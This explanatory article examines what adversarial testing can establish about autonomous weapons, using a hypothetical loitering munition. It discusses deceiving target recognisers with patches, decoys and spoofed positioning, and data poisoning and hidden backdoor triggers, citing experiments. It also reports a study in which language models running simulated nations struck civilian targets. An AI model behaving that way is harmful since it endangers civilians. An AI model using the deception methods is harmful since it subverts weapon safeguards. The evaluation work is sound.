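# Pre-deployment adversarial testing of autonomous weapons: what it can establish and why critics doubt it is enough

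## Autonomous weapons and the idea of attacking them before the enemy does

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces test such weapons before they field them. Part of that work is adversarial testing, in which people or software try to make the weapon fail, as an enemy would. The group that plays the enemy is called the red team. If it finds a way to hide a tank from the weapon, or to make the weapon strike a bus, the designers can repair the fault before a real enemy finds it.

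People disagree about how much such tests can show. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, has warned against autonomous weapons since 2007 and argues that no test before fielding can guarantee lawful behaviour in war. He chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that began in 2009 and helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as he told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, because the uses are so complex and many of the gravest failures are very rare. Both sides therefore accept that the tests will be incomplete. The remaining questions are what an incomplete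 test, carried out by people who try hard to break the weapon, can establish about it, and whether that is enough to justify fielding it.

The question has some urgency in the United States. In a targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon accepts that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, although an official told the reporters that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets on its own. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered his staff to prepare a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. In the same order, he called for a new way of buying weapons that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project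 Agincourt*.

A hypothetical loitering munition illustrates the problem. Loitering munitions are small aircraft that circle over an area, look for a target and destroy themselves by diving into it. For 30 minutes, this one searches an area of 10 km by 10 km for armoured vehicles, which it attacks without an operator's approval.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The US Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, as long as they need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator"; the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" but otherwise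 kept the definition (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines a weapon's critical functions as selecting a target (searching, detecting, identifying, tracking) and attacking it. A weapon that does both without human intervention is autonomous. After launch it reacts to whatever matches its target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that it treats as a target, so the person who launched it does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. Autonomy in this sense does not depend on technical sophistication. A crude device with a few fixed rules can be fully autonomous in its targeting, while an aircraft that flies itself may leave every targeting decision to a person.

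The example munition is autonomous under both definitions because the commander picks the square, the half hour and the class of target, and the software picks the vehicle. The definitions could conflict over the American phrase "specific target groups". A commander who sends the munition after one particular tank company has arguably selected a group, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous under the American definition, but he still would not know which tank it would hit. States debating these weapons in Geneva have not agreed on a definition either, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement as a critical gap in US policy.

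Existing weapons vary in how autonomous they are. Drones with terminal guidance are the most like ordinary guided missiles. A pilot flies the drone by radio and marks a target on a screen. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone over the last stretch, often because jamming has cut the radio link. A person has chosen the target, so the drone is not autonomous under either definition unless the software can switch to another target after the link is lost.

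Missile defence guns meet both definitions. The Phalanx gun on warships and the German MANTIS gun, which shoots down mortar shells, can detect and fire at an incoming projectile faster than a person could approve the shot. Few critics object to them, largely because their use is limited. The ICRC reported in 2019 that most such systems stay in one place, run in automatic mode for short periods, guard ships or bases where there are few civilians, and have a human supervisor who can switch them off. Sharkey told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that he regards them as weapons that sense and react to military objects, and that armies need the protection. The maker of MANTIS advertises that the system can also work out where a mortar was fired from. If the system fired back at that spot by itself, without a check for civilians, Sharkey would count it as an autonomous weapon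 of the kind he opposes.

Loitering munitions lie further along. The HAROP circles for a long time and dives on enemy radars, which it finds by their radio emissions. Sharkey calls weapons of this type "cusp" weapons, because the software treats the radar as part of an air defence battery when it could be on a hospital roof. Richard Moyes, who runs the campaign group Article 36 and gave evidence beside him, put the HAROP at the edge of what he would accept. He worries that users become less able to predict the weapon's behaviour as the area grows, the flight lengthens and the target profile becomes more complicated. The example munition has a more complicated target profile than the HAROP, because a radar emits a distinctive signal, whereas an armoured vehicle has to be told apart from lorries, tractors and wrecks by its appearance.

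Public evidence is scarcer beyond this point. Sharkey described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone as "apparently fully autonomous" and added that he had no real evidence about its trials. The most reliable count comes from a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The survey found 49 existing systems that fit the Red Cross definition, but it did not claim to be complete.

### The parts of the weapon

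A red team has to decide which part of the weapon to attack. The Department of Defense describes an autonomous system's work as a four-step loop (observe, orient, decide, act), and the example munition has seven parts that together carry out the loop.

- The sensors turn the outside world into data. The munition has a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a receiver for satellite positioning. Dust, rain and distance all degrade what they deliver.
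- The recogniser compares the sensor data with the target profile and gives each object a score for how likely it is to be an armoured vehicle. Here it is a neural network, software that has learned from thousands of labelled pictures instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.
- The planner decides what to do with the score: search on, fly closer for a second look, attack, or give up. It also has to budget the battery and the 30 minutes.
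- Navigation works out where the munition is and flies the route. If it is wrong, the munition can leave its square and attack a correctly recognised tank that belongs to somebody else.
- The data link connects the munition to the people who launched it. The munition does not ask for permission, but a recall order would have to come this way.
- Weapon release arms the warhead and commits the munition to its dive. It is the last point at which software can hold back.
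- The operator draws the square, sets the time and launches. Operators make mistakes too, for example when they work from an old map or trust the recogniser more than it deserves.

Engineers can test the recogniser and the planner millions of times in simulation because both are entirely software. The sensors and the weapon release interact with the physical world, so simulated tests of them are only as good as the simulation's model of heat, light and mud. Noise, delay or poor calibration in one component can also grow as it passes through the others, and the Department of Defense warns that an integrated system can fail even when every component works properly on its own. For example, if the thermal camera reads slightly cold, the recogniser might give a real tank a middling score. The planner would then send the munition closer to make sure, and the munition's half hour could run out over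 a field before it can attack.

### The ordinary kinds of test

Verification means checking a weapon against its written specification. If the specification requires the recogniser to reject 99 out of 100 lorries at a range of one kilometre, testers show it lorries at that range and count how many it rejects. Validation means checking the weapon against what its users need, in the most realistic setting testers can arrange. A munition may pass verification but fail validation because its specification covers lorries but does not cover combine harvesters, which are common in the country where the army plans to use it.

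Developmental testing takes place during design. Engineers from the manufacturer and the government look for faults, fix them and check that the weapon meets its specification. Under US rules, this testing starts while officials are still writing the requirements, so that someone can object to a requirement that no test could measure.

Operational testing checks whether the weapon is fit for use by giving it to ordinary military users under realistic conditions. The soldiers who launch the munition have had only the normal training course, and they may be tired and cold.

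Traditionally, operational testing followed developmental testing. The Department of Defense now wants the two to overlap and to continue after fielding, because an autonomous system's software keeps changing. It acknowledges that the speed of such testing can conflict with its quality. Adversarial testing can be part of both stages. During development, an engineer can feed altered images to the recognition software. In an operational test, a red team can place decoys on the range and observe how the soldiers and the munition respond.

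### From war games to AI systems

The "red" in "red team" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed in Prussia early in the nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice from there to the Cold War simulations of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government, where red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up standing red teams, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question their own side's assumptions. In this military tradition, a red team could attack a plan before anyone had built anything.

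Computer security specialists adopted the name for a narrower job. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified computer systems. Companies later hired similar groups, at first called "tiger teams", for penetration testing, which is an authorised attempt to break into a network and report the way in. After 2001 the better teams widened their methods again, trying the doors of the building and sending false emails to staff as well as probing the software.

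AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from the security world. Few people in the field knew it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet within a year DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the practice has since narrowed to finding flaws in the model, with little attention to the system and the people around it. Their criticism applies fairly strongly to weapons. A red team that fools the munition's recogniser has tested one part out of seven, and does not yet know whether the planner would have acted on the mistake.

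Adversarial testing usually has low stakes, as a public exercise in the autumn of 2024 illustrates. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled to make three language models misbehave. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. They lost almost nothing when an attempt failed, and their successes hurt nobody.

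An enemy of the munition, by contrast, can attack it without an account or a keyboard by changing the scene its sensors observe. He can put a tarpaulin over a warm engine or a stove inside a plywood tank. He may want the munition to miss, or he may want a wrongful engagement, in which it attacks something it was not meant to attack. Because the munition moves, each decision changes what its sensors pick up next, which a fixed set of test images cannot reproduce. Testers cannot send a lethal weapon over a crowded road to find out whether it would strike, so they use inert warheads, empty vehicles and simulated crounds, all of which make the test less realistic. Live trials also wear out or destroy munitions, which limits how often a red team can try again. The Department of Defense points out that when no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards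 the designer, the developer and the tester.

### One kind of evidence among several

Red teams look for the worst case. One successful trick proves that a failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often, because the team searched for the failure instead of sampling ordinary use. To learn how often the munition mistakes a tractor for a tank when no enemy is near, testers need many trials that represent those conditions. A team that thinks only about deception may never test a tractor, because the civilians on it are not trying to deceive anyone.

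Adversarial testing also depends on a guess about how the enemy will behave, which may be wrong. The Department of Defense lists this first among the method's drawbacks and treats adversarial testing as one of more than twenty methods. Another is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design obeys a stated rule in every state the model allows. It could show that the planner never orders an attack while navigation puts the munition outside its square, which no number of red-team sorties could show, although it could not show that navigation had the position right. Kennedy and colleagues, who favour more red teaming and want the public to take part, also treat it as one part of testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and say it cannot solve every problem.

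Experts can find some dangers without attacking the system. Before the flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a team of experts worked through its control structure on paper and asked at each point what would happen if a command came too early, too late or not at all. Although the aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for transferring control between the human and the software. The findings led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

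## Deciding what the test must show and which enemy to assume

The army that orders the example munition wants it to attack only military targets. A munition that never attacked anything would satisfy this demand. Testers also cannot check the demand as it stands, because it does not specify which objects count as military targets, where and when the munition must tell them apart from others, or how many mistakes the army will accept.

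US policy on autonomous weapons contains a similarly vague requirement. Reviewers must check that a weapon's design leaves its users "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. Testers can't measure whether a weapon meets the requirement until somebody defines "appropriate".

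### From a demand to a testable claim

*Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* (Middleton, 2021) shows how to make vague requirements testable. In one example, an uncrewed ground vehicle must use "adequate" jamming on "priority" threats while "minimizing" the power it transmits. A tester has no criterion for judging any of the three quoted words. In the improved version, the vehicle must jam at least four threats at once, in the order of a written list, whenever friendly forces come within 130% of a threat's range. The beam must be between 15 and 25 degrees wide. A tester can then set up four threats, drive a friendly vehicle towards them and check each number.

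Detailed requirements can also go wrong. The Department of Defense gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. They write that the arm shall not touch objects and that it shall grasp the tool, which is itself an object. If they list the objects to avoid, the arm may hit anything the list omits. Other engineers delete the whole behaviour as untestable, leaving the designer to guess what the customer wanted. The department blames this partly on requirements being written before anyone knows which situations the system will meet. Plans written for human operators also leave out much that people can infer, such as that the tank outside a war museum is not a target.

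For the munition, a testable claim might read as follows. The numbers are invented.

> Soldiers launch the munition by day, in dry weather, over open farmland, with visibility of at least 5 km. Intelligence has found at least 20 enemy armoured vehicles in the square, among no more than 1,000 vehicles in all. Under these conditions, fewer than 1 sortie in 100 ends in a wrongful engagement, and at least 60 in 100 end in an attack on an enemy tank, infantry fighting vehicle or self-propelled gun. The testers must be 95% confident of each figure.

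The first two sentences set the operating envelope, meaning the places, times, conditions and target types for which the army would approve the weapon. The test measures the share of sorties that end in a particular way, against thresholds of 1 in 100 and 60 in 100. The second threshold rules out a munition that stays safe by never attacking. The confidence level limits the chance that an unsafe munition passes by luck. If the munition's true rate of wrongful engagements were 1 in 100 or higher, no more than 5% of such test campaigns would pass it. Showing with high confidence that a munition meets a strict threshold takes many sorties.

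The word "enemy" matters in this claim. Both armies in the war in Ukraine use the T-72 tank, so a munition that recognises T-72s perfectly could still destroy one on its own side. If the claim said only "armoured vehicle", the testers would have to count that strike as a success.

The figure of 1 in 100 expresses how much risk to civilians and friendly troops somebody is willing to accept, so no engineer can derive it from the design. The Department of Defense wants that tolerance in writing before deployment. A single figure may be too crude, since it counts an attack on an empty tractor the same as one on a full bus. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which summarizes 22 practices that American, Chinese, European and Indian experts agreed on, says test plans should identify the catastrophic errors that could occur and how to prevent them.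 The army could add a much stricter limit for buses.

The operating envelope also keeps the test to a manageable size. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, light, terrain, traffic, friendly forces and enemy tactics can combine in billions or trillions of ways. For example, 13 factors with five settings each give about 1.2 billion combinations. Leaving out night, snow and towns removes most of them, but the claim then doesn't cover use in any of those conditions. If the army later wants to use the munition in a city, it needs a new claim and new tests.

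The testers also need to record more than whether a sortie passed. Middleton objects to measuring only the percentage of time a vehicle spent in its correct place in a formation, because that figure does not show how far out of place the vehicle was or why. He would record the vehicle's actual and perceived positions second by second. For the munition, the equivalent record would include the recogniser's score for each vehicle, the munition's estimate of its own position and the planner's decision. When the munition dives on a combine harvester, the engineers can then see whether the recogniser mistook the harvester for a target or the planner attacked despite a low score.

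### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

A manufacturer might prefer to advertise the recogniser's accuracy, the share of all vehicles that it classifies correctly. Suppose the square holds 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are armoured, and the recogniser catches 95% of the armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 19 armoured vehicles and about 10 others, and it misses one armoured vehicle. That is about 11 errors in 1,000 vehicles, so its accuracy is 98.9%. If the army sends enough munitions to attack every flagged vehicle, about a third of the roughly 29 attacks are wrongful.

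A single munition can attack only once, but if it meets the vehicles in random order and dives on the first one it flags, the chance that it has picked the wrong kind is still about one in three.

The cause is the base rate, the share of armoured vehicles among all the vehicles present. The 1% error rate is small, but it applies to 980 vehicles, while the 95% applies to only 20. In the table, the recogniser stays the same and only the number of armoured vehicles in the square changes.

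| Armoured vehicles among 1,000 | Correct attacks | Wrongful attacks | Share of attacks that are wrongful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 8 | 4% | 98.2% |
| 20 | 19 | 9.8 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10 | 84% | 99.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 99.0% |

Accuracy rises slightly as the weapon becomes more dangerous to everyone else in the square. A useless recogniser that never flagged anything would still be 98% accurate in the second row.

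Two other standard measures are more informative. Recall is the share of armoured vehicles that the recogniser catches, here 95%. Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that really are armoured, here about 66%. Precision depends on the mix of vehicles in the square as well as on the recogniser. A manufacturer who tests on pictures in which half the vehicles are armoured will report a precision of about 99%, but that figure will not hold over farmland, where a much smaller share are.

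The bottom row describes a plausible event, because tanks can leave between the intelligence report and the launch. Suppose the munition searches 10 of its 100 square kilometres and passes 98 civilian vehicles. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of them is 0.99^98, or about 37%. In the other 63% of sorties it attacks a civilian vehicle. Real errors tend to cluster, since a recogniser that mistakes one combine harvester for a tank will probably mistake the next one of the same model, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Either way, the claim has to be expressed as wrongful engagements per sortie, for a stated number of vehicles of each kind.

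Engineers can reduce wrongful attacks by raising the score a target needs for the planner to accept it, but the munition then misses more tanks. In *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, a thesis for the US Air Force's graduate school, Rosario (2007) works out how to vary this cut-off during flight when one real target lies among randomly scattered false ones. His solution depends on accurate battlefield intelligence about the density of false targets.

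The invented claim is hard to meet. If every sortie ends in an attack and the recogniser still catches 19 of the 20 armoured vehicles, it can wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 5,000 of the others to keep wrongful engagements below 1 in 100. The recogniser in the example wrongly flags 1 in 100 of them.

### Writing down the enemy

So far nobody has tried to deceive the munition. A threat model is a written statement of what the assumed attacker knows, wants, can reach and can afford. Two possible threat models for the munition follow.

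| | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the recogniser | Has read that the munition looks for the shape and heat of tanks | Has a working copy of the software from a munition that failed to explode |
| Physical access | His own vehicles | His own vehicles, civilian vehicles on roads he controls, and the radio signals that the munition receives |
| Budget | $200 per vehicle | $5 million and a laboratory |
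| Time to adapt | One night | Three months, then a week after each software update |
| Aim | Hide his tanks | Hide his tanks, lure the munition onto civilians, or turn it on its owner |

The weak attacker will try mud, branches and a wet tarpaulin over the engine, all of which a red team can reproduce in an afternoon. The strong attacker can test thousands of disguises against his copy of the recogniser and use only the best ones in the field. He might also turn the munition on its owner by broadcasting false positioning signals, so that it searches an area full of the owner's tanks. A munition that withstands the weak attacker's methods may still fail against either of these.

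Hiding lowers recall, and luring raises the share of civilian vehicles that the recogniser flags. If the attacker raises that share from 1% to 5%, for example by making lorries look like tanks, the recogniser flags 49 civilian vehicles along with the 19 armoured ones, and 72% of the attacks are wrongful. Hiding can also endanger civilians, even if the attacker does not intend to harm them. If he conceals half of his tanks so well that recall falls to 50%, the recogniser flags 10 armoured vehicles and still about 10 civilian ones. The wrongful share of attacks rises from a third to a half, because the munition keeps searching among civilian vehicles after it has missed the tanks.

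Testing against both attackers and reporting the results separately is more useful than testing only against the strong one. The army has good reason to assume that the strong attacker knows the software, because the enemy can collect munitions that land without exploding. But if he also had unlimited money and time, he would probably defeat every design, and the army would not learn which design to buy or what to repair. A red team cannot supply an ordinary failure rate, so the claim about an attacker should instead state a limit on what he can achieve with a given effort. For example, it could state that a red team with the strong attacker's means, working for ten days, finds no disguise that makes the munition dive on a civilian lorry in more than 1 attempt out of 10.

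### What the Pentagon's guidebook asks for

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook describes adversarial testing as the use of simulated enemy forces and AI to find a system's weak points and work out what would happen if an enemy exploited them. Testers should search for vulnerabilities repeatedly, using different kinds of attack, and adapt the search as they learn more about the system. For the munition, they would test every new version of the recogniser against the old disguises and some new ones.

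The department also wants simulated adversaries that behave realistically. In a simulation of the square, software could drive the enemy tanks and learn from each sortie to use barns, bridges and traffic for cover. Finally, testers should check a weapon's layered defences against several types of attack. Suppose the munition takes a second look from another angle before it dives, and a separate monitor blocks attacks outside the square. A painted lorry might fool the munition on the first look but not the second. False positioning signals could defeat the monitor without any disguise, so a red team has to try the attacks in combination.

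The guidebook sets no pass mark for any of this and does not specify how strong the simulated enemy should be, so each weapon programme must decide both. The department cautions that assumptions about the enemy may not match real threats, and elsewhere in the guidebook it explains why. Realistic data on how enemies will behave in a future war do not exist. Hostile states also conceal their plans and tactics and try to mislead American observers, so the threat model rests on intelligence that the enemy has partly shaped.

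Middleton wants a contract to name the exact threats that a system must detect, with the expected parameters of each, so that the army can hold the manufacturer to it. Yet he also asks how any requirement can provide for an enemy who learns and thinks. If a contract names three kinds of decoy, the manufacturer has a reason to defeat those three, but the enemy can build a fourth. An independent red team, which the CNAS summary recommends, can partly correct for this if it may depart from the list and the manufacturer does not know in advance what it will try, but it can only try attacks it has thought of.

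### Which legal duties a test can measure

A weapon can meet its specification and still carry out an unlawful attack. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians, keep each attack proportionate and take feasible precautions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions for these rules. The CNAS summary recommends that states design their tests so that reviewers can evaluate compliance with the law. The Department of Defense acknowledges that requirements do not usually describe ethical behaviour in a testable form.

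Distinction is the easiest of these duties to measure, at least in part. On a test range, the testers know what every vehicle is and can count the attacks on the wrong ones. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, similarly put language models in charge of nations in 90 simulated crises and counted how often each model chose civilian targets and "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces. All three models attacked civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. These were general-purpose models without military adaptation, so the figures are weak evidence about a munition, but they show that testers can compare how well systems follow a legal rule.

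The count works only where an object's appearance settles its status. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, treats distinction mainly as a matter of training and test data. He works for Scale AI, a company that supplies AI to the US military. He imagines a surveillance system watching a convoy of identical pickup trucks, of a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. He proposes testing such systems on thousands of ambiguous scenes, which would show how often a system reports more certainty than its sensor data supports. The tests could not teach the system to tell identical trucks apart, because the difference lies in who is driving and why. The munition avoids much of this problem by targeting only armoured vehicles, but not all of it, because some ambulances are armoured.

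Testers can also measure how well a weapon follows some precautions. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A red team can build a target that looks like a tank from the front and a school bus from the side, then count how often the munition breaks off the attack when the side comes into view.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Drinkall's study measures tolerance for civilian harm with a simulated casualty value, which rose from an average of 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 late in them. This value covers only the civilian side of the comparison. The military advantage of destroying a tank depends on whether it is leading an assault or broken down in a yard, and the tank may look the same on camera in both cases. *Ethical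 Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) likewise ties proportionality to the current situation and expects that some form of human control will usually be necessary.

Callahan agrees that an accuracy score cannot show whether an attack would be proportionate. He would test AI planning systems on benchmarks, which are sets of scored tactical problems, and wants a separate benchmark for each kind of mission. One problem might involve a command post near a school, and the test would check whether the system proposes a smaller bomb or advises against the strike when the harm would be excessive. He would also have red teams try to trick systems into breaking the law of war, and continue testing throughout a system's life because enemies change their tactics.

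The red teams fit the munition well, but the proportionality benchmark fits it badly because Callahan has in mind a system that advises a human commander. The munition has one warhead and can attack, wait or abort. The benchmark also needs an answer key, and if military lawyers disagree about whether a strike is excessive, it measures agreement with whichever lawyer wrote the key. Drinkall says he does not score his models against objectively correct decisions, since wartime decisions rarely have a single right answer.

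The army can replace the judgement with a rule. It could forbid the munition to attack when it detects a person or a civilian vehicle within 50 metres of the target, and leave the commander to decide before launch whether any attack in that square would be proportionate. Testers can measure how well the munition follows the rule, but not whether 50 metres is the right distance for every tank in the square. An enemy who learns of the rule can also protect a tank by parking it beside a bus.

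Callahan's proposal does not cover surrender. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, but tank crews have no single agreed way to do this. They might hang out a white cloth, turn the gun to the rear or climb out with their hands up. A test can measure how often the recogniser detects a white cloth at 500 metres, but it cannot cover every sign a crew might improvise. Critics such as Sharkey doubt that any test could capture the judgement needed to recognise surrender. If the designers program the munition to spare every tank with a white cloth, the weak attacker in the threat model gains a new disguise that costs far less than $200.

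## Testing whether the weapon's target recognition can be fooled

Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the munition's recogniser, a neural network, until its scores match the labels on the training pictures. The network can learn to use any pattern in those pictures that improves the match. It may recognise a tank by its turret, gun and tracks, as a person does, but it may also rely on the texture of the paint or the churned mud around most tanks in the training pictures.

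*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a US National Academies study for the Air Force, explains that image-recognition networks cannot reliably detect when a picture differs from everything in their training data. A little extra sensor noise, invisible to the human eye, can be enough to cause errors. The chapter's best-known example is a stop sign that researchers altered so that a network classified it as a speed limit sign.

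### The formula for an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a learned recogniser misreads it. The standard formula describes the most damaging one:

> max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

- x is the original picture, a long list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue.
- δ (delta) is the list of changes that the attacker adds to those numbers.
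- f is the recogniser, so f(x + δ) is its answer to the altered picture.
- y is the correct answer, here "armoured vehicle".
- L is the loss, a measure of error. It is close to zero when the recogniser gives the correct answer with high confidence and large when it confidently gives a wrong one.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, often taken as the largest change to any single number, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on that size.

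The attacker searches all the changes within the limit for the one that causes the largest error.

Tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect because they add up. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the recogniser multiplies each number by a weight of plus or minus 0.001 and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker moves every number by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that lowers the score, the score drops by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but they often behave much like one when the changes are small. An attacker with a copy of the software can calculate the right direction for each number.

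The formula assumes that the attacker can edit the picture after the camera has taken it. The munition's enemy has to change the scene instead, usually with a patch, which is a printed pattern fixed to a vehicle or laid beside it. The patch can use strong colours, but it changes only the area it covers. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) lists three further limits: the printer cannot reproduce every colour, the patch has to fit on a flat panel of the vehicle, and the camera loses fine detail from a height. In the paper's example, a patch 2 metres wide has 256 by 256 small squares, and each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres. The patch therefore fills only about 36 by 36 pixels, and about seven squares in a row blur into one pixel.

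### What the red team looks for

Patches, mud and branches all alter a vehicle's appearance, whether to hide a tank or to make a lorry look like one.

A decoy is an object built to pass for a target, such as an inflatable tank. The recogniser may be working as designed when it flags one, since a good decoy would fool many people too. The red team therefore wants to know how crude a decoy can be before the recogniser rejects it. Sensor deception alters what the instruments record, for example through glare in the daylight camera or a false heat source. False positioning signals also deceive a sensor, but they affect navigation rather than target recognition.

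An enemy who can tamper with the training data long before the munition flies may teach the recogniser a mistake that suits him. Engineers call this data poisoning. He may not need to break into a computer, because he can influence what appears in video from the front if the army uses it to retrain the recogniser. The committee calls this an inherent trade-off, since retraining also helps the recogniser keep up with changing conditions.

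A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a form of poisoning that ordinary tests are likely to miss. The recogniser performs normally until its input contains a pattern that the attacker chose in advance, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants. According to the committee, testers cannot try all possible triggers. For example, a trigger made of 16 squares, each in one of eight colours, could take about 280 trillion forms. At a million tests per second, testers would need almost nine years to try each form once, at a single size and position.

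The committee instead recommends making the data hard to reach and monitoring the system in use for signs of degraded performance. Testers can plant a trigger to check that the monitor detects the failure it causes. Monitoring would work better for a surveillance drone that flies every day than for the munition, which attacks only once and so provides very little performance to track.

Finally, the recogniser can fail even when no enemy is trying to fool it. If it has never been trained on pictures from freezing weather, it will be unreliable in a cold winter. Dirt on a lens, a changed landscape or an update to the sensor's software can also make it less reliable, often too gradually for anyone to notice. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added simulated snow, rain, fog, autumn colours and changes of light to overhead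 pictures of cars. Their detector's mean average precision, a standard score that rewards finding cars and penalises false alarms, fell from 56% to 34%.

### Experiments with vehicles seen from the air

In most published experiments, researchers paste the patch into existing pictures by computer. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen, Chin and colleagues also printed their patches and tested them outdoors. They trained a common type of detector on about 20,000 overhead pictures of cars. With complete knowledge of that detector, they designed a roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and a set of three strips to lay around a car. They then filmed three of their own cars, on a street from the tenth floor of a building (40 metres up) and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

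The table shows the drop in the detector's confidence that it had found a car. The digital figures are averages over all the cars in the test pictures, and the outdoor ranges cover individual cars in different conditions.

| Scene and patch | Digital, designed pattern | Digital, random pattern | Outdoors, designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 71% | 29% | 66–80% |
| Street, strips around the car | 81% | 22% | 25–57% |
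| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 51% | 25–79% |

The strips beat the roof patch in the edited street pictures but did worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest this is because small placement errors and changes in viewpoint disrupt strips on the ground, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. A red team that worked only with edited pictures could therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

The outdoor results show that a physical attack can work against a known detector. However, Du and colleagues did not test random patterns outdoors, so some of the effect may come from covering part of the roof, whatever the pattern. A drop in confidence also does not always hide the car. If the detector reports every object that scores at least 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.95 is still reported after a 25% drop, which leaves it at 0.71, but not after an 80% drop, which leaves it at 0.19.

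In Woo and Lee's digital tests on street pictures, a designed roof patch cut mean average precision from 56% to 6%, and a random one cut it to 20%, so the random pattern alone accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the designed patterns, but on this measure that holds only for a pair of strips on either side of the car, where random patterns lowered mean average precision by 17 points and designed ones lowered it by 45. The confidence scores support their view better. The outdoor figures they print come from Du and colleagues, so they are not a second physical experiment.

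Shrestha and colleagues compared each of their patches with a control of the same size, mostly in simulation. Their attacker had full access to two recognition models, and they also tested the patches on others. Against four detectors, the patches' success rate was never more than 2.6 percentage points higher than the control's. Some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects, were more vulnerable.

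They then ran a physical trial with printed decals and detected no effect. But the trial could only rule out success rates above 13.3%, and the rate in simulation was 12.1%. The attack may therefore have worked as well in the physical world as it did in simulation, or not at all.

These mixed results fit the difference between the two attackers in the munition's threat model. Du and colleagues designed each pattern against the detector they meant to fool, much like the strong attacker, who has a captured copy of the software. An attacker who has to guess at the software should expect less success. Shrestha and colleagues also cite Hartnett and colleagues, who printed patches for use against overhead detectors, found the attack much harder than earlier work implied, and concluded that the real threat may be lower.

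### Distance, angle and a second sensor

Patches tend to lose their effect with distance. Den Hollander and colleagues found this for patches meant to hide vehicles from the air, according to Shrestha and colleagues. Outdoor results from Du and colleagues fit this pattern. For a grey car parked in the sun, the roof patch cut the detector's confidence by 75% from 40 metres and by 49% from 60 metres. For a white car, the cuts were 72% and 25%. The two distances were tested in different places, with different cameras, patches and surroundings, so distance may explain only part of the gap.

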